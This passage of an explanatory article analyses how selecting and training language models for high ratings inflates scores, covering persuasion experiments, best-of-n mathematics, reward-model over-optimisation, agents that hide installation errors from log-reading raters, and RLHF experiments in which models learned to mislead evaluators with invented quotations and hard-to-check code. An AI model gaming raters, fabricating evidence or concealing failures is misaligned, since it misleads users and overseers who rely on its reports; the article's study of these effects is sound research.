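Some experiments suggest that knowing the person matters more. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate social and political questions with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, its odds of increasing a participant's agreement were 81% higher than a human opponent's. Without them, its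 odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

Those figures both compare GPT-4 with people, so neither directly measures the value of personal data. Dividing one by the other gives a better idea:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

Personal data thus raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. The article originally reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues changed the P value to 0.07 in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The 95% interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher odds, so the result is compatible with both no benefit and a very large one.

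Much of this uncertainty comes from sample size. Salvi and colleagues ran 150 debates with personalised GPT-4 and 150 with the ordinary version. A study of that size could not reliably detect an improvement as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025. The two results are measured on different scales and do not necessarily conflict.

The debate format may also have made personal data more useful. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not use many arguments. If a long list of claims can replace personal knowledge, that knowledge should matter most when messages are short. The evidence for this explanation is weak, though, because the measured features of GPT-4's writing were very similar with and without the personal data. Participants also had to defend a randomly assigned side. In every condition except personalised GPT-4,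 they tended to move further towards that side, so the generic effect was much weaker than in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

How much personalization helps may also depend on the kind of data and the subject. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT could write effective messages for people with particular personality traits, moral values or political orientations. Their seven small studies covered consumer marketing, health and politics. A personality profile may be more useful than a person's age or education, and people's reasons for buying a product may vary more than their reasons for supporting a policy.

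The benefit of tailoring also depends on what researchers compare it with. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals that were generic, correctly tailored to the recipient, or wrongly tailored. The wrongly tailored appeals did worst in both of its studies. The correctly tailored ones raised more than the generic ones in one study but not in the other. A study that compared only correct and wrong tailoring would overstate the value of personal data, because a generic message avoids the harm of a bad match. Comparing tailored messages with a weak generic one would also overstate it. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Argyle and colleagues found only modest gains from personalisation over a well-crafted generic message.

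*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4 messages tailored to personal attributes were persuasive, but no more so than generic ones, even when they used more attributes. One explanation they consider is that GPT-4 misjudged what particular groups believe. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with their critics that this result did not show that AI personalisation cannot work, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it. They expected other experiments to find some benefit.

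The later experiments, which included many more people and used the data in more ways, did find a small benefit. They ended in May 2025, and newer models may be better at using personal information. A company with months of someone's conversations would also have much richer data than a short survey provides.

### From changing opinions to scoring answers

These experiments show that a model can persuade people without personal data, but they do not measure score inflation, because participants reported their own views on policy rather than grading an answer. Most policy questions have no agreed correct answer, so an opinion change of 8.5 points can't be treated as an error of that size. Some of it may be a sensible response to good evidence. A rater who accepts the coffee plan, by contrast, has made a mistake.

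An answer's score can also differ from its effect on opinions, since a rater might admire an argument and still disagree with its conclusion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much people donated. The ratings of argument strength in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues are closer to an answer's score, but they came from people the AI had just tried to persuade, not from detached raters reading arguments meant for someone else.

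The personal data in these experiments consisted mostly of demographic facts, opinions and reasons for them. None of the eight strategies in the 2025 experiments was to praise the participant. The gain of 0.43 points is therefore weak evidence about flattery, which can raise ratings even when a model has no data about the user. A chatbot can praise someone for what they have just typed, so some of the effect without personal data could have come from flattery. The fixed 200-word messages are better evidence of persuasion without such praise, because they could not respond to anything the reader typed.

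Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations in the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The decline matters for political campaigns but does little to protect ratings from persuasion, because raters usually score an answer soon after reading it.

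## How selection for high scores turns into score inflation

A persuasive wrong answer misleads whoever rates it. The damage grows when a developer generates many answers and keeps those with the best ratings, because anything that raises a rating becomes more common among the answers kept. In the simplest version, best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to a question, a person or reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

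### How a gain in score divides into parts

We model the score as the sum of quality, personalised flattery and generic persuasiveness, leaving out noise for now. We assume that each part varies from answer to answer independently of the others and follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The variance of a part, which is the square of its standard deviation, measures how much it varies. Because the parts are independent, the variance of the score is the sum of their variances.

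The expected gain in each part then takes three steps to work out:

1. The highest of n scores lies above the average score by the score's standard deviation times a number m, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral for such values. For the maximum it is m = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx, where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. This comes to about 1.03 for 4 answers, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000.
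2. On average, each part contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its variance. If generic persuasiveness makes up a quarter of the variance, it makes up a quarter of the lead.
3. Multiplying the lead by the part's share of the variance gives

gain in a part = (variance of the part / standard deviation of the score) × m

The second step is a known result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a version of it for a score made up of true quality and independent error. The result is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

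### What happens when flattery is removed

Suppose the variances are 1 for quality, 0.64 for flattery and 0.36 for generic persuasiveness. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. When recipients rate the answers, the variance of the score is 2 and its standard deviation is about 1.41. If detached raters ignore flattery completely, the variance falls to 1.36 and the standard deviation to about 1.17. With 16 answers, the expected gains are:

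| Part of the score | Recipients rate | Detached raters rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| Personalised flattery | 0.80 | 0 |
| Generic persuasiveness | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Total inflation | 1.25 | 0.55 |

With detached raters, inflation falls by more than half and the chosen answer is better. But the generic part of the inflation grows by about a fifth, even though these raters are no easier to persuade than the recipients were.

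Selection raises generic persuasiveness more when the raters are not the users, because only one answer can win. When users rate the answers themselves, some answers win mainly by flattering them, and these are often no better or more persuasive than average. When other people rate, flattering the user no longer helps, so the winner must lead on quality or generic persuasiveness, and the gains in both rise by the same 21%. In the coffee example, the answer that praises the user's energy loses its advantage, so a sound answer is more likely to win, but so is the 900-word answer with the irrelevant survey.

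Noise would work like flattery in this calculation. If its variance were 0.64, averaging it away would raise the gains in quality and generic persuasiveness by the same 21%. A similar problem can arise when developers correct a reward model for one known bias. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), such corrections redirect optimisation pressure.

Choosing from more answers increases every gain by the same proportion. If detached raters chose from 1,000 answers instead of 16, the selected answer would have a quality gain of 2.78 and inflation of 1.00. Under these assumptions, stronger selection always improves quality, but it also increases the amount by which the score overstates the improvement.

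### Tasks at the limit of a model's ability

The result is much worse when the answers hardly differ in quality. If a task is almost too hard for a model, most of its 16 attempts will be about equally poor, so selecting the highest-scoring one can improve quality only a little. Suppose the variance of quality is only 0.04 and the other variances stay the same.

With detached raters, quality rises by 0.11 and inflation is 1.01, so inflation makes up 90% of the gain in score. With recipients as raters, quality rises by 0.07 and inflation is 1.73, or 96% of the gain. Detached raters still help because they remove 1.11 points of flattery, but inflation from generic persuasiveness rises from 0.62 to 1.01, which cancels about a third of that improvement.

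Quality also varies little on very easy tasks, where nearly every answer is right. Inflation then makes up the same share of the gain in score, but it does less harm because the persuasive winner is right too. On hard tasks the winner may well be wrong, and raters find errors hardest to spot.

*Kevin* (2025) describes a similar case, in which researchers trained a model to write fast programs for graphics chips. An automatic test scored the programs, with no human rater involved. In early experiments, a smaller model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. When the model could not write a correct program, such tricks were probably the only outputs that earned any reward, so training reinforced them. The researchers switched to a more capable model, but it still sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the important ones unchanged.

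### When quality and persuasiveness are related

The assumption that the parts are independent is unrealistic. People who know a subject tend to sound confident, for example, which links quality and persuasiveness positively. Space spent on impressive but irrelevant evidence can crowd out useful content, which links them negatively. If the parts still follow a joint normal distribution, the formula needs only one change:

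gain in a part = (covariance of the part with the score / standard deviation of the score) × m

The covariance between quality and the score is the variance of quality plus the covariances between quality and the score's other parts. If those covariances are negative enough to make the total negative, selecting for high scores lowers quality.

Selecting for high scores can easily lower quality on hard tasks. With detached raters, a quality variance of 0.04 and a correlation of −0.5 between quality and generic persuasiveness, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers lowers quality by 0.07 and adds 1.00 of inflation. In this setting, any correlation below about −0.33 lowers quality. When quality varies as much as in the first example, a correlation of −0.5 still lets quality improve by 1.42, with only 0.12 of inflation.

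A rater with no overall bias can still be a poor guide to the best answer, because the size of the rater's errors can depend on quality even when the errors are uncorrelated with it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which a rater's errors average zero at every level of quality. The rater scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes large random errors on those in the middle. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large errors in their favor, so under extreme selection the expected quality returns to the average.

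### Rare but very large errors

Selection also does more harm when a few answers have enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. A very high sum of values from such a distribution usually comes from one extreme value, whereas with normal distributions it usually comes from several moderately high ones.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error in a score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the answers that reach it end up no better on average than answers chosen at random. They also proved that if the error is still independent but its tail is light enough, expected quality keeps rising for as long as better answers exist.

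Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick, such as an invented survey, that adds 20 points to its score regardless of quality. The other numbers are the same as for detached raters in the first example. If the highest-scoring of 16 answers is selected, the trick is usually absent and the expected quality gain is about 1.5. Among 1,000 answers, the trick appears at least once 63% of the time, and an answer containing it then always gets the highest score. The expected quality gain falls to about 1.2, compared with 2.8 without the trick. A developer who looked only at scores would see a large improvement.

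To find out how realistic this is, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text, and used one of them to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for text that would earn an extreme score but found only small gains. This suggests that the errors had light tails too. However, both reward models were small, and no search can cover every possible text. A person's errors may also be distributed differently from a reward model's.

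### The rise and fall of quality under optimisation

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how quality changes as selection becomes stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model came from the InstructGPT project, so its scores reflected the preferences of contractors who mostly had not asked the questions. The researchers had the gold model label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

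At first both scores rose. Under stronger optimisation, the small model's score continued to rise while the gold score levelled off and fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. To describe it, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. For best-of-n selection, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score changes by

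- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where training changes the model itself

Here α describes the early improvement and β the later damage, and both vary with the reward model and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

According to this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the score peaked at n = 1,000, doubling d and losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion answers. Best-of-n selection is therefore hard to push that far, at least on this curve. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

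The normal model cannot explain the fall, because it predicts that quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training examples, the reward model may continue to favour length far beyond the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that the fall comes from a dependence between error and quality, since the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails.

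More data and larger reward models improved the results. The gap between the two scores was almost the same for language models with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters. This is some evidence against the idea that capability by itself increases inflation, but Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could do so, and today's models are far more capable.

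The experiment's main limitation for studying detached raters is that it treats the gold model as correct by definition. Its curves measure how badly a small reward model imitates its rater, but not the rater's own errors. If people prefer confident wrong answers, a reward model that imitates them perfectly will too, and its curve would show no over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment does not cover the rater's errors.

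The same limit applies to collecting fresh ratings during training. Gao and colleagues estimated that retraining the reward model k times would add βd log k to the final gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less each time. New ratings correct errors in how the reward model predicts raters' judgments, but they still contain any mistakes the raters keep making.

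### What later work changed

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4's choices as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Other weaknesses may have taken the place of length, but the experiment did not establish the reason.

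Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n selection to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that, for best-of-n and several related methods, true quality has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall inevitable, but the theorem also allows steady improvement. A developer with a reliable measure of quality can use this result to find the best selection strength.

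Another option is to rely less on the top score. In soft best-of-n selection, the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to e^(λ × score), so a lower λ gives lower-scoring answers a better chance. Khalaf and colleagues found that this reduced over-optimisation in language models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robot-control models choosing from 75 possible actions and found only a modest benefit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts points from answers that look unusual to the reward model. Quality then kept improving as n grew, whereas with ordinary selection it rose and then fell. Such a penalty is less likely to help against generic persuasiveness, because a confident answer with several citations does not look unusual.

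The normal model has also gained support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the approach of Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and choices among up to 8,192 answers. They propose that the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on KL divergence. The dependence on M fitted their data closely, and they conclude that optimising against a reward model is much like choosing among independent normal draws with the help of noisy comparisons.

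This law implies strongly diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, would raise the gain by only 40%. The theory also treats errors in the comparisons as random, so it does not cover mistakes that most raters share.

A rater's accuracy on an ordinary test may be a poor guide to how well it works in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained AI judges to compare short stories, then used them to train story-writing models. The gold standard was a larger model trained on Reddit readers' votes. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold standard more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold standard rated the story-writing model higher when it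 had been trained with a verdict-only judge.

In one run, the writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. The writer trained by the matching verdict-only judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Raychev and colleagues also caution that the gold model may be wrong about stories unlike the human ones it learned from. Still, the result shows that a judge can do well on ordinary answers and worse on answers a model learns to write for it.

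### When training finds new tactics

Best-of-n selection can only choose among answers that the model already writes. If a model never invents a survey, the raters' tendency to favor invented surveys adds nothing to the variance of the score, and selection cannot exploit it. Reinforcement learning can also reward only tactics that appear in the model's answers. But it samples a very large number of answers, and each time a tactic is rewarded, it becomes more common and the model can refine it.

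Inflation can accumulate quickly over repeated rounds of selection and training. On the hard task, detached raters choosing the best of 16 answers gain 0.11 in quality and 1.01 in inflation. Suppose the model is then trained until its average answer is as good and as persuasive as that winner, and the raters select again. If the variances stay the same, five rounds add roughly 0.6 to quality and 5.0 to inflation. In practice, quality might stop improving sooner as the model reaches its limit, while newly discovered tactics maintain the variance in persuasiveness.

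*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models that answer questions about images before and after reinforcement learning, to test whether training creates new failures or only leaves old ones uncorrected. Answers that exploited the scoring were more common among the cases where training had raised the reward than among all cases, which suggests that training had created some of the failures. When the reward for chart questions depended only on the answer's format, the reward rose 4.7-fold but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. A reward for format alone is much cruder than a human rating, so the gap would probably be smaller with human raters.

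### When the rater sees only part of what happened

In all these cases, the rater saw the whole answer and could still misjudge it. When an AI system browses the web or operates a computer, the rater may see only a summary of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what training rewards in this situation.

In their main example, an AI agent sets up software on a user's computer, and a person rates the work from a log file. The agent has installed some drivers and can now try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. If it installs CUDA normally, the log records success or failure. If it turns off error messages first, the log doesn't record a failure. So when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may never have tried to install it, or it may have failed and hidden the failure.

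Lang and colleagues give 1 point for the drivers and another 10 for a successful CUDA installation. A failed installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r points. Suppose r is 5 and the installation succeeds 80% of the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure.

| What the agent does | True value | Value as judged from the log |
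|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA normally | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Installs CUDA with errors hidden | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. In general, hiding an error earns a higher rating than reporting it whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% here. A rater who suspects a hidden failure in one silent log out of five is not especially gullible, but would have to be far more suspicious for honesty to earn the higher rating.

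Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the trained agent with the best possible one. They measure overestimation as the average amount by which the work looks better than it is, counting cases where it looks worse as zero, and they measure underestimation the opposite way.

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the agent's work looks better to the rater than the best agent's would, and that the rater overestimates it more. This definition does not require any intention to deceive.
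- **Overjustification** means that the rater underestimates the agent's work less than the best agent's, but that the work is truly worth less. The agent has given up real value to make a good impression.

They prove that if the rater's view depends only on what happened, and the agent that looks best is not truly the best, at least one of these failures must occur. This is because an agent's apparent value minus its true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. Replacing the best agent with one that looks better but is worth less increases this difference, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall.

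A second example shows overjustification. The agent has installed the programming language Python, worth 1 point, and can try to add the NumPy package, worth another 5. If the attempt fails, the total drops to 0. The normal log records only errors, so an empty log may mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent never tried. A detailed log would prove success, but the user doesn't want to read it, so it lowers the total by, say, 1 point.

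With an 80% chance of success, the normal installation is truly worth 4.8 points and the one with a detailed log 4.0. If the rater thinks silence means success only 20% of the time, the normal installation looks worth 1.6, and training favours the detailed log, which adds clutter. If the rater thinks silence means success 90% of the time, the agent gets the highest score by not installing NumPy at all, because the silent log gets undeserved credit and looks worth 5.5.

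Users can often find out what a log leaves out. The person who asked for CUDA will notice when a program that needs it does not run, but a rater who only scores the log will not. The coffee plan has a similar omission. A rater who reads "according to a survey of subscription businesses" learns that there was a survey but not that it covered software companies.

A rater who has less context than the user therefore allows more deceptive inflation and more overjustification. Long explanations and extra citations may partly be overjustification, since they reassure the rater about things the user already knows, and the user has to read them. Making raters more suspicious would reduce deceptive inflation but could increase overjustification.

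Users do not always see more than raters. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users rate answers without seeing the web pages the model read. A company could let its raters know more about the work than the user does by showing them those pages or the full record of an agent's actions.

The theory assumes a rater who is not swayed by flattery, length or a confident tone and who forms a sensible expectation from the visible evidence. The failures still arise, so careful reading alone cannot prevent them. The experiments used simulated raters, and in the CUDA example the agent began hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted. These results show that the mathematics works, but they don't measure how often real agents behave this way.

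Training can partly correct for missing information if developers know what the rater saw and believed. With that knowledge, Lang and colleagues obtained the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. For some cases, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests the simpler approach of training the reward model only on what the rater saw, so that it does not learn to connect hidden events with good ratings. But developers cannot recover some information from any number of ratings. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so the ratings cannot show how much the user would mind.

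## What happened when models were trained against detached raters

If raters share a weakness for persuasive answers, training a model to win their approval should raise approval faster than correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They paid people to judge answers from two small models before and after reinforcement learning. In all three versions of the experiment, approval rose while correctness barely changed. Other researchers later found serious flaws in the training. These flaws do not change how people judged the answers, but they make it less certain that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect.

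### The tasks and the rewards

Wen and colleagues needed tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. One task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For each question, the researchers kept the correct option and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice.

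The other task used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. The model wrote a program, and unit tests checked whether it gave the right outputs for different inputs. APPS has 34 unit tests per problem on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

During reinforcement learning, an automatic reward stood in for human raters. The researchers tried two rewards for the reading task and one for programming:

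- The task-specific reward came from a reward model trained on about 8,500 human judgements of answers and arguments in the reading task.
- The general reward came from a reward model trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.
- The programming reward went to any program that passed the two easiest unit tests for its problem.

Only the task-specific reward model learned from detached raters. The other learned from Arena voters, who are recipients of the answers they judge. The programming reward also imitated detached raters. In a pilot study, evaluators had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. Passing the two easiest tests predicted evaluators' verdicts better than actual correctness did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.49), and nearly as well as one evaluator's verdicts predicted another's (0.63).

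### The people who judged the answers

People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions for each version of the experiment. The 35 evaluators for the reading task came from Upwork, a freelancing website, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The ten evaluators for programming were mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. All were detached raters, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

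Evaluators of the reading task had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was correct. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage, so the evaluators had to search for the relevant part. Evaluators of the programs had ten minutes and could run each program on inputs they made up. All evaluators rated their confidence in the answer as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

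Evaluators earned more for accurate judgements. In the reading task, a correct judgement earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. In programming, pay ranged from $1 for a fully confident wrong verdict to $9 for a fully confident correct one. The researchers had also trained the evaluators and dropped those who did badly, including some who simply agreed with the model. The remaining evaluators therefore had more reason to judge carefully than raters paid a fixed amount per answer.

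### What training changed

The table shows the results before and after reinforcement learning. The error rate is the share of all answers that evaluators judged wrongly. The false positive rate covers only questions the model answered incorrectly both before and after training, to keep the comparison fair.

| Reward | Approval (points) | Correctness (points) | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
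| General, reading | +9.4 | −1.8 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Task-specific, reading | +6.0 | Barely changed | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | Barely changed | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After models were trained with either reading reward, evaluators accepted about two-thirds of the models' wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, evaluators made errors 58.5% of the time, more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

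Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's answers than on the original model's. The average increase was statistically significant in each case, though only barely in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators. Laziness does not explain the errors, because evaluators of the reading task used their full three minutes on both models' answers, and evaluators of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

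### From approval to inflation

This experiment allows a direct estimate of score inflation. Each verdict is a score of 1 for approval or 0 for rejection. A rater who could check everything would give 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, so the average quality is simply the share of correct answers. Inflation is therefore approval minus correctness, and the amount that training added is

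added inflation = gain in approval − gain in correctness

With the general reward, the added inflation is 9.4 − (−1.8) = 11.2 percentage points. For the other two rewards, Wen and colleagues write only that correctness barely increased, so the added inflation is slightly below 6.0 points for the task-specific reward and slightly below 14.3 for programming. Any general strictness or leniency among the evaluators would affect both approval figures and largely cancel out. Because the evaluators were detached, nearly all of the added inflation should be generic persuasiveness rather than personalised flattery.

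Added inflation is a net figure, because evaluators make two kinds of mistake that push approval in opposite directions:

approval − correctness = wrong answers accepted − right answers rejected

error rate = wrong answers accepted + right answers rejected

Each quantity is a share of all answers. Since Wen and colleagues report the error rate, the two equations show how much each kind of mistake changed. The calculation below assumes that correctness did not change with the task-specific and programming rewards.

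| Reward | Added inflation | Change in wrong answers accepted | Change in right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, reading | 11.2 | +9.3 | −1.9 |
| Task-specific, reading | About 6 | About +11 | About +5 |
| Programming | About 14 | About +14 | About 0 |

The task-specific reward increased false acceptances more than the general reward did. It also led evaluators to reject or doubt more right answers, which lowered its added inflation. That figure was the smallest of the three and understated the harm. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen a modest improvement, even though people had become much worse at judging the model.

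These figures are rough. If each answer received one verdict, the standard error of a difference in approval between two sets of 250 answers is about 4.5 percentage points. The 6-point gain could easily be due to chance, and the 9.4-point gain is only about twice the standard error. The increases in the false positive rate are much larger and so less likely to be due to chance, although each comes from only about 100 questions.

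To test whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. They rewarded a reading answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. By the same subtraction, this training probably made answers look worse than they were. In the reading task, training did not reward better arguments, and evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure". Reinforcement learning therefore does not inflate scores by itself, and the choice of reward matters a great deal.

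### How the wrong answers became more convincing

In the reading task, the model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or had little to do with the answer. After training, its inventions were more persuasive. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong option with a general argument about publishers' savings. Afterwards, it defended the same option with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of dates, researchers' names and sums in billions of dollars. The evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the statistics as a reason. The trained model also picked out real fragments of the text that seemed to support a wrong option, which can mislead even a rater who looks them up.

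Training also made the model contradict itself less often. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators could easily notice. The trained model's reasoning errors were subtler.

In programming, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first one. The trained model had never seen these tests, but it had learned to handle the simple inputs that people tend to try. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests instead of following the code. For one problem, the original program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained one only 26.8%, yet the evaluator missed the errors in the trained program, while the original's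 clear structure made its mistake easy to find.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method they adapted had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

### Flaws in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment. They found in its code that the model in the reading task had seen at most the first 482 tokens of each passage during reinforcement learning, less than a tenth of an average passage. They asked GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88% of them lacked enough information to answer the questions.

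The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. They could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the text, so the model was not penalized for inventing quotations.

A model in this position can do little more than guess and defend its guess. The model that Wen and colleagues released chose option B 88.5% of the time. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning, the resulting model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers. In the original experiment, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, and guessing would score 50%.

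Chandna and colleagues then fixed the general-reward experiment. They gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, which required switching to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that could handle longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an option, instead of justifying its choice afterwards. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

To check whether the passages or the other changes had caused the improvement, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text accounts for most of the improvement. However, the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. They take this as a sign that the original result is fragile, since changing the model or prompt was enough to remove it.

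That last test is limited evidence against the original result because it measures only whether accuracy falls as the reward rises. Inflation also grows when approval rises and accuracy stays the same. In the original result, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, which could be noise, and most of the 11.2 points of added inflation came from the rise in approval. A model whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments become more convincing would still mislead raters.

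The repaired experiment also does not show that inflation disappeared. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how much approval the repaired model would have gained. Its accuracy rose by 23 points. If approval had risen by 30 points, inflation would have grown by 7 points, and if approval had risen by 15, inflation would have fallen by 8. Judging 250 answers from before training and 250 from after, at three minutes each, would take 25 hours and cost at most $1,500 at the rates Wen and colleagues paid.

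The programming task has milder problems. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit and lost their endings. The model's output was limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was harder for people to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task. But most of the descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running the programs, so the result is less doubtful than those for reading. A more basic objection is that the reward used only two easy tests when dozens were available. A developer with a full set of tests would normally use them all, as Wen and colleagues did when they measured true correctness.

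### The reply, and how far it succeeds

Jiaxin Wen, the original paper's first author, told Chandna and colleagues that the missing passages were part of the design. Wen said real raters do not have time to check a long article, so a reward model without the article was meant to simulate them. Judges in earlier research on debate had not seen the whole passage either. Wen also said that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies, unlike the largest AI developers, may not be able to afford training on long ones. Wen added that nobody had instructed the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for doing so.

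The argument about raters' time is partly convincing. A rater who does not open a source is much like a reward model that never receives it, and most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues opened no sources. But if raters look up one quotation in ten, an invented quotation will sometimes lower the model's score, and training can discourage it. In the experiment that used the reward model, the evaluators had the passage and could search it for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The judges in the research on debate also had help that the reward model lacked, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

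The argument about shortened texts is weaker. Developers often trim texts to save computing power, but removing so much that most questions become unanswerable is different. A developer who noticed this would fix it, because the model cannot learn to answer correctly from such texts. Current models can also read much longer texts than the 2023 model could. The paper presents its method as a standard form of RLHF without mentioning that passages were shortened or that the reward model was missing passages, so readers could not know that the model answering the questions usually lacked the information it needed.

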